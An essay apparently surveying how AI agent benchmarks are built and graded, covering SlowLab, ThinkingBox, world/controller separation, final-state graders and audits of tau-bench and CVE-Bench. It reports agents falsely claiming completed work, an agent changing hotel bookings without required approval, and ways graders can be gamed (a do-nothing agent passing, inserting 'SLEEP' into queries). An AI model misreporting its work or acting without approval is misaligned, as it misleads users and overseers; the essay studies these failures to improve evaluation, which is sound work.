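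State-checking programs and rubric-based verifiers grade each subtask from the world's final state and the files the agent produced. They apply an average of 195 criteria per project, or roughly 6,200 in all. The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal agent harness and 38.5% with a widely used one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project.

The failure to complete any project adds little to the subtask scores. If every project had only five subtasks, and an agent completed each independently 38.5% of the time, it would have a 0.8% chance (0.385⁵) of finishing a given project and would finish an average of about 0.3 projects out of 32. Similarly, an agent that independently met each of a subtask's 20 criteria 95% of the time would fully complete only 36% of such subtasks, so the low scores are compatible with an agent that does most of the work correctly.

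The comparison with isolated subtasks says more. Chua tested a subset of the subtasks on their own, with identical scoring criteria, and found that agents did substantially worse on them inside complete projects. The difficulty of the subtasks can't explain this gap, but at least three other things could:

- The agent may have started the subtask with a wrong value or a bad file from an earlier stage.
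- It may have lost track of a requirement in a long history.
- It may have completed the subtask and damaged the result later, which a grader that reads only the final state would score as a failure.

Replacing the project's state with a correct checkpoint partway through, while keeping the agent's long history, would help to separate these causes. If the agent then did well, its own mistakes were probably the cause of its earlier failures. If it still did badly, the length of the history would be a better explanation. Grading a subtask when the agent finishes it and again at the end of the project would reveal any later damage.

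### SlowLab: a year that the agent cannot undo

In most office tasks, an agent that notices a mistake can fix it, for example by moving a meeting back. Ding and Feng wanted to test decisions that can't be reversed. In SlowLab, released in October 2026, an agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for 365 days. Crop type, greenhouse properties and prices differ between sites, and the agent has to learn about them by experiment.

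For each crop, the agent chooses six settings, including day and night temperature, the carbon dioxide target and the hours of extra light. It can't change them once the crop is growing. A crop occupies its compartment for 180 days, followed by two days of cleaning, so each compartment has time for about two crops in the year. If the agent stops a crop early, it loses the whole crop, and it learns a crop's profit only at the end. After the year, it recommends one set of settings. A separate program computes the average profit from those settings in three years of weather that the agent never saw, with planting in January and in July.

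This scoring rule limits how far mistakes compound. In Vending-Bench, the score is the money the agent has made, so a bad purchase lowers it directly. In SlowLab, a failed crop takes up one compartment for half a year, and the agent loses whatever it could have learned from a better experiment there. The lost crop itself doesn't count against the score, so an agent can have a terrible year and still score well if it draws the right conclusion.

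Ding and Feng tested three cheap language models on 48 sites and compared them with a numerical optimiser. The table shows the average profit, in euros per square metre, from the settings each recommended before its first experiment and after a year in which it could read measurements while the crops grew.

| | Before the year | After the year |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical optimiser | 29.34 | 33.62 |
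| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

The optimiser started from a standard grower's setting, which earns 29.34 euros without any experiments. The language models reached only about that level after a year of experiments. They trailed the optimiser partly because Ding and Feng didn't give them the standard setting, and partly because they gained less during the year. The gap also depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng increased the heat exchange through the side walls on 16 of the sites, the optimiser's lead over GLM and DeepSeek shrank to 0.90 and 2.19 euros, and MiMo finished slightly ahead of the optimiser.

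In at least 94% of campaigns with access to measurements, the models planted nothing new until the whole first batch had finished, so nothing they read in the meantime could affect the next planting. They could have left a compartment empty and planted it in mid-season, as the optimiser did. The models stopped a growing crop in only one of 288 such campaigns. This caution probably did little harm, because no method, including the optimiser, did significantly better with the measurements than with each crop's final totals alone. Ding and Feng also gave the evidence from finished campaigns to other models and to the optimiser's own analysis, and the new recommendations were not significantly better. They conclude that the problem was where the models started and which settings they tried.

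Stronger models might well do better. Ding and Feng turned off DeepSeek's extended reasoning and capped GLM's, and running a campaign under both conditions cost between 5 and 8 US cents in model use.

Researchers can return to an earlier point in a campaign, although the agent can't. Ding and Feng stored every message, and when they replayed 12 campaigns on another computer, the records matched bit for bit. They also used saved campaigns to run a controlled experiment. Each model made its plan for the first day once, and the campaign then split into two branches, one with access to measurements during the season and one without, so both branches began with the same crops in the same compartments.

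The stored messages helped Ding and Feng correct their results after they found a bug. A tool that predicts a crop's profit had been receiving the settings in the wrong order, which roughly doubled its error halfway through a crop's growth. The bug affected all 192 of the optimiser's campaigns, which they reran from the start, and 26 campaigns by language models. For those 26, they replayed 559 recorded model calls, checked every outgoing message against the original, and let the model continue live from the first faulty prediction. The correction raised the optimiser's average from 31.10 to 33.62 euros, which widened its lead. The replay restored the greenhouse and the conversation exactly, but the models ran on their providers' servers and the campaigns resumed days after they had begun, so a provider could have changed the model in the meantime.

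## Separating the world from the task controller

The task controller restores the world before each trial and saves its final state afterwards. The agent must not be able to do the same. An agent that could reset the calendar could erase its mistakes, and one that could read the stored answer would not need to do the task. Builders therefore divide a benchmark according to the information each part has:

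- The world has its records, its rules and the code of its tools, but not the task or the correct answer.
- The task controller has the task, the ground truth and the grader.
- The agent has the instruction, a list of permitted tools and the responses those tools return.

In the calendar example, the world's code can move event 17 to any hour, but only the task controller stores the correct answer, Wednesday at 15:00. A builder can check the separation by deleting every task from the benchmark. The world should still run, and its tools should respond as before.

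The idea is older than language-model agents. *Lifeworld Analysis* defines an environment E as a pair (S, A), where S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. It defines a control problem as a pair (E, G), where the goal G is a subset of S. In the calendar example, the states are the possible contents of the table, and G contains one of them. Choosing a different G gives a new problem in the same environment.

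*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) converted results from 30 benchmarks to a common format and found that current benchmarks put the boundary between the world and the task controller in different places. It defines a task as an instruction plus a starting state. The world therefore contains records that somebody chose for the task, such as the three calendar events, but nothing in it marks them as relevant.

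### A minimal interface

Four functions are enough to express the separation. The agent may use only the one marked [A].

```
WORLD
      reset(start_state, allowed_tools)   load the records
 [A]  call_tool(name, arguments)          apply the rules, return a response
      read_state()                        return all records, change nothing

TASK CONTROLLER
      score(task, start, final, transcript)   return 0 or 1

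run_trial(task, agent):
    reset(task.start_state, task.allowed_tools)
    start = read_state()
    transcript = [task.instruction, task.allowed_tools]
    repeat until the agent stops or runs out of steps:
        request  = agent(transcript)
        response = call_tool(request.name, request.arguments)
        add request and response to transcript
    final = read_state()
    save(start, final, transcript)
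    return score(task, start, final, transcript)
```

`call_tool` has to refuse any tool that is not on the permitted list, because a model might guess the name of an unlisted tool. `score` works from saved copies, so it can run again after the world has shut down.

The grader can use only the evidence that the controller passes to it. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes graders automatically, starts from a contract that specifies this evidence. For τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the grader receives the messages and the state of the database before and after the trial, and it cannot run if it requires anything else.

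A list of permitted tools offers less protection if the agent can run code, since the code might read the grader's files. *VerifierBench* (2026), in which agents write graders for existing tasks, lets the agent run code in the task's environment through the function `run_public`. The benchmark withholds its own reference grader and the cases it uses to test the agent's grader.

### A ThinkingBox run, step by step

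Microsoft released ThinkingBox in August 2026 to test agents on office work such as hotel bookings, insurance claims and IT support. One code repository contains the program that runs trials, and another contains the simulated businesses and their tasks. In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. The agent has to add the request to the booking and mark the ticket solved.

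Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* divides a run into six steps:

1. Load the task. The program combines the records that the travel tasks share with the records for this task, and selects the tools.
2. Create an isolated session. The program sends a session ID, the starting records and the list of permitted tools to the Session Proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent and the simulated business. The proxy starts a new process for the business and loads the records.
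3. Run the conversation. The agent receives the guest's request and calls tools through the proxy. Another language model plays the guest and supplies the booking reference when the agent asks for it.
4. Collect the effects. The program retrieves the resulting records through the proxy and stores them with the transcript, the tool calls and the final response.
5. Execute the test. Python code compares the records with the required ones. In this task, a judge model also answers one narrow question about the agent's reply.
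6. Destroy the session. The proxy stops the process, even if the run has failed.

The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. MCP covers single tool calls but not managing a whole trial, so each ThinkingBox server adds three reserved tools. `__reserved__init` loads the starting records, `__reserved__geteffects` returns the effects, and `__reserved__teardown` prepares the server to shut down. The proxy calls them in steps 2, 4 and 6, and they never appear in the agent's tool list. The first two correspond to `reset` and `read_state` in the minimal interface.

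The proxy also keeps parallel trials apart. Each trial has its own session ID and processes, and the proxy uses the ID to send every tool call to that trial's copy of the business. The controller later uses the same ID to collect the effects from the copy the agent changed.

Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the documentation for an adapter that connects the system to other software, describes the same boundary for the agent. The model can list tools, call them and send messages, but only a trusted program may call `finish`. The model cannot access the starting state, the guest's private information, the test code or the collected effects. Hugging Face calls everything beyond this boundary the "environment", including the grader, which is an example of the inconsistent boundaries that Krsteski and colleagues found.

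### Reasons for the separation

The most practical reason for the separation is that one world can serve many tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on ThinkingBox, describes a simulated retailer with 11 business systems, 22 database tables and 33 tools that supports 98 tasks. Adding another task requires a customer request, a few records and a check, but no change to the retailer's code. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), language models write tasks for synthetic websites and a program to check each one. One task is to sort a list of apartments by price and report the name and price of the first.

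The world can also change while the task stays the same. *EmbodiedStudio* (2026), a platform for building robot simulations, keeps the scene, the task and the scoring rules in separate programs, so a builder can rearrange a kitchen without rewriting the code that checks whether the robot put the food in the fridge.

If researchers have kept the final states, they can correct a faulty grader and rerun it on those states without running the agents again. Regrading costs almost nothing compared with new runs. Li and colleagues estimate that running 18 models on ThinkingBox's tasks, with 10,140 trials per model, cost about $57,600 in inference, of which o3-pro accounted for $36,803.

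The quiet-room task shows why a correction might be necessary. Microsoft's article requires the booking to contain the entry "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". Li and colleagues print a GPT-5.4 run with the same booking reference that passed even though the agent entered only "quiet room", which the check in Microsoft's article would reject. Either the article shows a simplified version of the task, or the required state changed between versions. Anyone with the saved records can score the run under both rules.

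Other researchers have used saved attempts to study the graders themselves. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) had experts judge the transcripts and final files from 24 banking tasks. Two experts independently made each of 2,464 judgments, and a senior reviewer settled the result. The researchers could then compare automatic graders with the experts on the same work. Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored results under different rules and found that requiring an agent to pass every check can put task success near zero even when the agent passes many of them. This kind of comparison requires the result of each check, because the number of checks passed can't be recovered from a stored total of 0.

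Rescoring has limits, however. ThinkingBox compares hashes of whole databases, so a researcher who had saved only the hash could not later exclude an irrelevant field from the comparison. A mistake in the world or the instruction usually requires new trials, since the agent might have acted differently without it.

Separation also helps hide the answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend isolating agents completely from the ground truth, which KernelBench failed to do. ThinkingBox withholds the expected records from both the agent and the simulated customer, so the customer cannot reveal them in conversation. This protects the answer only during a trial. Microsoft has published the tasks and their checks on GitHub, where an agent with web access could find them, and a future model could learn them in training.

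The separation also lets the grader attribute changes to the agent. In ThinkingBox, only the agent can call the tools that change records, and each trial starts from a fresh copy. If a refund is in the final state but not in the starting state, the agent must have caused it. In τ²-bench, the simulated user can also act on the shared world, so the starting and final states alone may not show who made a change. The grader would need a log of who made each call.

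### Where the boundary is hard to draw

Some tasks need distractors, wrong options that look plausible. In StuLife, Cai and colleagues had the world generate them around the answer during the trial, but a builder can instead have the controller load them in advance as ordinary records. For a library booking, the starting state would include the correct seat and the unsuitable ones, and the library's code would apply the same search to every query, whatever the task.

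This is harder in a persistent world, where the required seat may already be taken. The controller would have to add a suitable seat between tasks, using another function that the agent can't call. It would also have to log the addition as its own, or a grader comparing the two states would attribute the new seat to the agent. Prepared records can also give away the answer. If only the correct seat has a full description, the agent can pick it out without checking the requirements.

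A benchmark can give a simulated customer its goal, which is part of the task, without breaking the separation, because the goal is different from the ground truth. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a guest who wants to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first, so the correct final state leaves the booking unchanged. The model playing the guest can argue for the change without any information about what the grader expects.

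In ThinkingBox, the simulated customer has no tools and no access to the database. It receives the facts it may disclose and its messages with the agent, but not the agent's tool calls. In one trial, a customer asked about the ticket for a missing package. The agent found the ticket and correctly reported that it was open, and the customer replied, "Thanks, that solves it." The trial failed because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold. If the customer had seen the expected records, it might have objected and led the agent to the answer.

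Li and colleagues' formal model includes the customer's private information in the state because it affects what happens next. In the software, it is better to make the customer a separate component with less information than the world or the controller.

Either the world or the grader can enforce a rule such as "refunds need approval", and the choice changes what the benchmark measures. If the world enforces the rule, the refund tool returns an error and the benchmark tests whether the agent responds sensibly. If the world allows an unapproved refund and the grader penalises it, the benchmark tests whether the agent follows the rule unprompted. In the terms of *Lifeworld Analysis*, the first option changes the environment E and the second changes the goal G.

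ThinkingBox enforces some rules through its tools and leaves others for the grader to check. The bank's access system refuses to grant an employee access to an application that the employee can already use. One agent received this error while trying to upgrade someone's read-only access, then told him that the upgrade was complete. The insurer's billing system lets an agent grant a third payment extension to a customer whose limit is two a year, but the grader then fails the trial. In the hotel task, Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. If the tool had blocked these changes, the booking would have stayed intact, but researchers would have learned less about how the model behaves when nothing stops it.

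By default, a simulation should enforce the same rules as the real system. If a hotel's software refuses refunds without an approval code, the simulated software should too. If only the staff manual forbids such refunds, the simulated software should allow them and the grader should check whether the agent followed the rule. The agent must then be able to find the rule, so ThinkingBox provides the policies. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which agents compete for survival on a grid, similarly enforces physical rules, such as death when an agent's water runs out, but not the limits that agents set for their own conduct. Researchers can therefore compare what the agents do with what they said they would do.

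### Costs and remaining errors

Running the world as a separate service adds a network hop to every tool call, a small delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. Setup is a greater burden, because before the Hugging Face adapter can run a trial, somebody has to start the proxy, the business servers and a search engine, and provide models to act as the agent, the customer and the judge. A failure in any of these can look like a failure by the agent. Hugging Face reports infrastructure failures separately for this reason, whereas Li and colleagues count them as unsuccessful trials in their published scores.

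The world and the grader must also stay compatible. If a builder renames the field `special_requests`, a check that reads the old name will fail every agent. The adapter therefore uses one fixed release of the tasks and servers, so builders have less freedom to update the parts independently.

Builders must also check more tasks by hand, because a world without access to the task cannot adjust itself to make the task solvable. Li and colleagues inspected each of their 507 tasks and removed those with broken tools, inconsistent starting records or ambiguous goals.

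Changing the grader is easier than keeping the software around it from affecting the results. Li and colleagues ran HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming tasks, inside ThinkingBox by adding the task data and a connection to the official grader, which they left unchanged. The published scores of four older OpenAI models fell within the 95% intervals of the new runs. On two tasks, however, instead of returning its code, GPT-3.5 Turbo called a reporting tool that ThinkingBox gives every agent. Both attempts failed, although the grader was working correctly.

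Even a cleanly separated grader can check the wrong thing. The airline section of τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct final database is then identical to the starting one. Comparing the agent's database with that correct state can't distinguish refusing a request from ignoring it, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

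Li and colleagues require their checks to reject an agent that does nothing. In the hotel task, the agent has to leave the booking alone and also handle the case records correctly. After further training, Qwen3.8-27B left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts, but in one attempt the records lacked an expected tag.

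## Grading the final state

That missing tag made an otherwise correct trial fail. Whether the trial should have failed depends on which records the grader compares and how closely they have to match.

A final-state grader is a function of two inputs: s₀, the state before the agent's first action, and s_T, the state when the trial ends. In most benchmarks it checks whether s_T belongs to a set G of acceptable states:

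grade(s₀, s_T) = 1 if s_T is in G, and 0 otherwise.

Builders often describe G in relation to the starting state, as in "event 17 has moved to Wednesday at 15:00 and every other row is the same as before". The grader can produce a false pass if G includes a state in which the task is unfinished, or a false fail if G leaves out a state in which the agent has succeeded.

### Complete states, chosen fields and numbers

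Under the strictest graders, the final state must exactly match one complete expected state. Builders often check this by comparing hashes, since changing one character anywhere in the database almost certainly changes the hash. A mismatch doesn't show where the states differ, so ThinkingBox's test program then lists the fields that differ.

An equality check catches every side effect that changes the database. Its typical error is the false fail, because it also rejects harmless differences, such as a note in the agent's own words or a timestamp that depends on how long the agent took. ThinkingBox seems to avoid both problems. In successful trials that Li and colleagues published, GPT-5.4 wrote long ticket descriptions in its own words, so the comparison evidently ignores that field. In the published trials, new tickets are timestamped 13:00:05 and updated ones 13:00:10, however many steps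 the agent took. An equality check can also produce false passes if the required state matches the starting state, because an agent that does nothing then passes.

Other graders check only chosen fields, for example whether a ticket's status is "solved". G then contains every state in which those fields have the right values, whatever the rest of the database looks like. Such a grader produces fewer false fails because it ignores irrelevant differences, but it also misses side effects in any field the builder didn't think to check.

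A grader can compare the starting and final states to list the rows that the agent added, changed or deleted. It then requires the expected changes and rejects any others. The builder can still allow some variation within an expected change, such as the wording of a note. Pysklo and colleagues grade Agent-Diff's office tasks using this kind of comparison.

In business simulations, the grader usually computes a number, such as the bank balance after a year. An agent can score well on that number without running the business well. Suppose one shopkeeping agent ends the year with $9,000 in the bank and $3,000 of stock, while another stops ordering in December and ends with $11,000 and empty shelves. The first agent would rank higher on net worth, which the original Vending-Bench reported, and the second on bank balance, which the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lists. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark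 builders to choose measures that an agent can't raise without doing the work, which is hard when the measure is money and the simulation stops on a known date.

A numeric score becomes a pass or fail only when the builder sets a threshold, and the threshold can be wrong too. Anthropic's guide describes several tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that told the agent to reach a stated score when the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions failed, and models that ignored the target and kept going did better. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, the grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score there rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and also gave the model a less restrictive agent harness. The guide doesn't separate the effects of the fixes from those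 of the new harness.

### The quiet-room booking

Microsoft's article on ThinkingBox opens with a trial in which the agent wrongly reports success. The agent asks the hotel guest for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request for a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines. But the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty, so the final state is not in G and the trial fails. A grader that checked only the agent's last message might have passed it.

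The agent has to add the preference, mark the support ticket as solved, and record the ticket's resolution as "modification-completed". The next table shows the results of applying five graders to that trial and to five invented variations. The tool-order grader requires exactly four calls: get the booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking, and update the ticket.

| What the agent did | Closing message | Tool order | Preference only | Three fields | All records |
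|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success but changed nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Did everything correctly, in the listed order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Did everything correctly, but read the ticket first | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Added the preference but left the ticket open | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Did everything correctly, but also changed the room to a suite | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
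| Did everything correctly, but wrote "far from the lift" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The third row shows the problem with requiring tool calls in a fixed order. The guest gets the same booking whether or not the agent reads the ticket first. Even if the agent has to read the booking before changing it, and change it before closing the ticket, it can look up the profile at any of four points or skip the lookup. That makes five valid sequences, and the grader accepts only one. Extra lookups and retries after an error add many more. GPT-5.4's successful run in Li and colleagues' paper has eight calls: two policy searches, four lookups and two updates. A grader that required the four-call list would have rejected it. Order matters in some tasks, such as when an agent needs approval before it acts, but a grader can check that one requirement without prescribing the whole sequence.

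Only the last grader detects the room change in the fifth row. The tool that adds a special request can also change the room type, the dates and the number of guests, so the agent can change the room in the same call that adds the request. A list of tool names doesn't show the change. The three assertions, which check two records in a travel database with 98 rows, don't show it either. A builder could add an assertion about the room type, but would also need to foresee every other mistake.

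The complete comparison also has a weakness, because it handles free text badly. As the last row shows, it can reject wording such as "far from the lift" that a hotel employee would understand. The builder can avoid this by telling the agent the exact phrase to enter, offering a list of codes, or having a language model judge only that field.

The agent must also tell the guest that the quiet room is subject to availability. No field stores what the agent said, and there are many correct ways to say it, so Microsoft uses a language model as a judge to answer a yes-or-no question about the agent's reply. Only 30 of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench have such a check. In the other 477, the agent's closing message doesn't affect the score.

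### What ThinkingBox-Bench found

Microsoft first published results for 12 models, each of which attempted all 507 tasks 20 times. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass@1, at 65.36%. It passed 91.12% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 25.25% in all 20 trials (pass^20). That means it always passed 128 tasks, never passed 45, and had mixed results on the other 334. If it had had a 65.36% chance of passing every task each time, pass^20 would have been about 0.02%, so it was more reliable on some tasks than on others.

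Li and colleagues have since extended the comparison to 18 models. The table shows seven of them. Pass^20 is the share of tasks that the model passed in every trial.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
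| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

For most models, Li and colleagues report a pass^20 higher than the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials, such as 30.62% for GPT-5.4, because their formula gives some credit for near misses. A task passed in 19 of 20 trials counts as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36 of a task. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, equals 241 of 507 tasks with no partial credit, so the published column seems to mix two methods.

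GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Astra is much more consistent. It always passed 231 tasks and never passed 147, while Kimi-K3 always passed 68 and never passed 31. A company would do better with Kimi-K3 if it can check the results and retry, and with Astra otherwise. Kimi-K3's results are also good evidence that most of the benchmark's tasks can be solved. Anthropic's guide warns that a task on which a strong model always fails is more often broken than hard, but Kimi-K3 passed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, so at most 31 can be impossible, unless some of those passes were false.

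Microsoft sorted the failed trials into four categories. The shares are averages over the 12 models.

| Category | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 77.5% | The agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup |
| Wrong state change | 12.1% | A tool worked, but the agent changed the wrong record or entered the wrong value |
| Response quality | 7.9% | The agent's reply was incomplete, contradictory or premature |
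| Missing state change | 2.5% | The agent looked things up but never tried to make the required change |

These categories describe symptoms, and their shares depend on the order of the sorting rules, because each trial goes into the first category that fits, starting with tool errors. In one trial, a customer complained about a $745 stand mixer that was 15 days late. The agent opened a ticket and marked it as solved, though company policy required it to stay on hold while the carrier investigated. The trial counts as a poor response because the agent's last message was the fragment "In the meantime?", but the agent also left the wrong status in the database.

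Microsoft writes that only 7.9% of the trials fail because of the final response, but most trials couldn't fail that way, since the response counts in only 30 tasks. Li and colleagues analyzed 79,853 failed trials by 12 models and found that 98.95% ended with a database that didn't match the required one. A wrong value appeared in 77.61% of the failed trials, and an unwanted record or other extra change in 43.30%. The last figure supports checking for side effects, though these faults overlap and the analysis doesn't show how many trials had no fault other than a side effect.

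Li and colleagues also measured how many failures a weaker grader would have missed. In 84.86% of the failed trials, the agent's final message contained no question. In 80.88%, the agent had also called a tool that changes records, and in 67.24% the last tool response contained no error either. The agents succeeded in 34% of all the trials in this analysis, but a grader that accepted any trial meeting all three conditions could have reported a success rate as high as 79%. This comparison treats the database check as correct, so it cannot identify trials that the check itself wrongly failed.

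### The 2025 checklist and audit

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist (July 2025) distinguishes two ways a score can mislead. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to test. The calendar task would lack task validity if the budget review were already on Wednesday when the trial began. A benchmark has outcome validity if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded, which would not be the case if the grader overlooked the deletion of Ben's site visit.

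For graders that compare states, the checklist has three rules:

- The ground truth should include every state that a successful agent could produce. Breaking this rule causes false fails.
- The grader should check irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones. Otherwise it passes agents that cause side effects.
- The required state should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by doing nothing or making random changes.

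Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had gaps in their reporting. For three benchmarks that compare states, the verdicts on the three rules were as follows:

| | All successful states included | Irrelevant state checked | Hard to reach trivially |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Yes | Yes | No |
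| WebArena | Yes | No | Yes |
| OSWorld | Yes | No | Yes |

WebArena tests agents on copies of websites. Its graders, like OSWorld's, checked only the parts of the state that each task was supposed to change, so an agent could delete an unrelated file and still pass.

The audit's best-known result is the empty agent's score of 38% (19 of 50) on τ-bench's airline tasks. The same agent passed 6% of the retail tasks. The flaw distorts measures of consistency even more than averages, because an agent that never acts gets the same result every time, so its airline pass^k is 38% for every k. On the airline leaderboard that Yao and colleagues published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a pass^1 of 46.0% and GPT-4o 42.0%, both ahead of the empty agent. But no listed agent had a published pass^2 above 32.6% or pass^4 above 22.5%, so the empty agent would have ranked first on either measure.

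Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. One way to pass was to make a site's database pause, because attackers can extract information from the length of the delay. The grader checked for this by searching the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran the command. This check alone had inflated the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The log was part of the final state, but it recorded the queries the agent had sent, which didn't prove that the database had paused.

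Two simple baselines catch many of these faults. A do-nothing agent should score zero, and a scripted correct solution should pass every task. Zhu and colleagues recommend both, but only one of the ten benchmarks they audited, GAIA, had published a result for a trivial agent.

### What later versions corrected

The audit gave τ-bench full marks for including every successful state and for having people verify the answers. It based the second score on the original paper's account, and later work contradicted both scores. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers, ambiguous descriptions and answers that violate the airline's policy. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26 tasks.

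Several groups have repaired the tasks instead of removing them. Yao and colleagues now direct users to τ²-bench, which includes fixes to the code and adds a telecom domain. *SABER* (2025) re-audited the airline and retail tasks and released a corrected set, τ-Bench Verified. Some retail tasks had told the agent to charge "the credit card" when the customer had several on file. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later incorporated many fixes from users into τ³-bench. *PolicyBank* (2026) instead leaves the faulty answers uncorrected and treats them as what the company really wants, so the agent has to learn where the written policy is wrong.

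Work on the original tasks continued into the autumn of 2026. *J-tau* (2026), which translated the benchmark into Japanese, looked for invalid tasks by running each one three times with an open model and examining those the model failed at least twice. This is a sensible way to find false fails, but it can't find a task that every agent passes for the wrong reason. Most repairs have the same bias, because people investigate and complain about failures, but rarely undeserved passes.

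τ³-bench may still let an agent that does nothing pass some tasks. Correcting the expected answers doesn't fix this, because an agent that correctly refuses a request also leaves the database unchanged. The builders would have to require a visible result, such as a ticket that records the refusal, or check the agent's reply.

### When the agent finds a better answer

Grading the final state can also reject a good solution. In a τ²-bench flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and, according to Anthropic's guide, came up with a better solution for the customer than the test's builders had foreseen. The trial counted as a failure because the final state didn't match the stored one.

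This was a false fail only if the airline would have accepted the solution. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines where τ²-bench's policies allow more than one answer. One rule prohibits changes to flights booked in basic economy, while another lets every customer upgrade to a higher cabin. An agent could therefore upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, a combination the policy doesn't address. A helpful employee might suggest it and a cautious one might refuse, and Cao considers both defensible.

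In another case, the policy mentions compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. Agents read the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld the compensation, but the stored answer includes it without any change or cancellation. On the two affected tasks, three models made 24 attempts in total and succeeded once.

Cao found that seven of the 50 airline tasks had more than one defensible answer. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its attempts at these tasks and 64.5% of its attempts at the others, while the other two models' pass rates differed by only about five points between the two groups. Cao argues that ordinary difficulty can't explain why the strongest model had the largest drop. However, the comparison is biased because a task could join the seven only if at least one attempt had failed, so every task that all the models always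 passed was counted among the others. The size of the drop is also uncertain because each model made only 28 attempts at the seven tasks. The ambiguities are better established, since Cao identified them from the policy text before reading any transcripts.

The maintainers of τ³-bench independently revised 29 airline tasks, including all seven of these, but left the policy unchanged. For the upgrade loophole, they added instructions that allow the workaround in one task and rule it out in another. Each task now has a clear answer, but anyone who writes a new task under the same policy will face the same ambiguity. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy, which would resolve the ambiguity in every such task.

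The retail tasks' policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected a score. For example, the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. Modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject any further changes, so agents that read this part of the policy differently can't produce different final states.

If two outcomes are both acceptable, the most direct solution is to put both in G. This works for an upgrade that the agent may either offer or refuse, but five independent choices of this kind would require listing 2⁵ = 32 acceptable databases. Assertions are then more practical, provided they still check that the agent hasn't changed records it shouldn't touch. Li and colleagues excluded from ThinkingBox-Bench every workflow with more than one defensible result. Their grader can therefore compare each trial with a single state, but the benchmark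 omits cases in which a support agent has to use its own judgement.

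## Requirements that the final state does not record

Even if a task has a single correct final state and the grader compares every record, an agent can reach that state in an unacceptable way. Suppose Clara and David have each paid $80 to a simulated shop, and Clara asks for a refund. Agent A refunds her order. Agent B refunds David's order by mistake, reverses that refund, and then refunds Clara's.

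| | Call | Order 501 (Clara) | Order 502 (David) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Paid | Paid |
| Agent A | refund(501) | Refunded | Paid |
| Agent B | refund(502) | Paid | Refunded |
| | reverse_refund(502) | Paid | Paid |
| | refund(501) | Refunded | Paid |

Both trials end with the same two rows, so a grader that sees only the starting state s₀ and the final state must give them the same score. Write F(h) for the final state that a history of actions h produces from s₀. For any two histories h and h′,

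if F(h) = F(h′), then grade(s₀, F(h)) = grade(s₀, F(h′)).

This is true of any grader that has only these inputs, even a careful person, and running more trials doesn't help. If the shop's policy counts agent B's detour as a failure, the grader must either wrongly pass B or wrongly fail A.

The final state also does not record what an agent read. An agent that opens every customer's payment details before making the correct refund leaves the world in the same state as one that opens only Clara's.

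How much a final state reveals depends on what the world stores. A real shop would probably have emailed David twice, and a simulation that stored those emails would end in different states for A and B. The time of the last change to each order would also distinguish B from A, but builders often leave timestamps out of the comparison.

The problem affects current benchmarks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, which tests office work in eight business areas. Artificial Analysis grades agents on the final databases, not the steps they took.

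### Storing the history in the state

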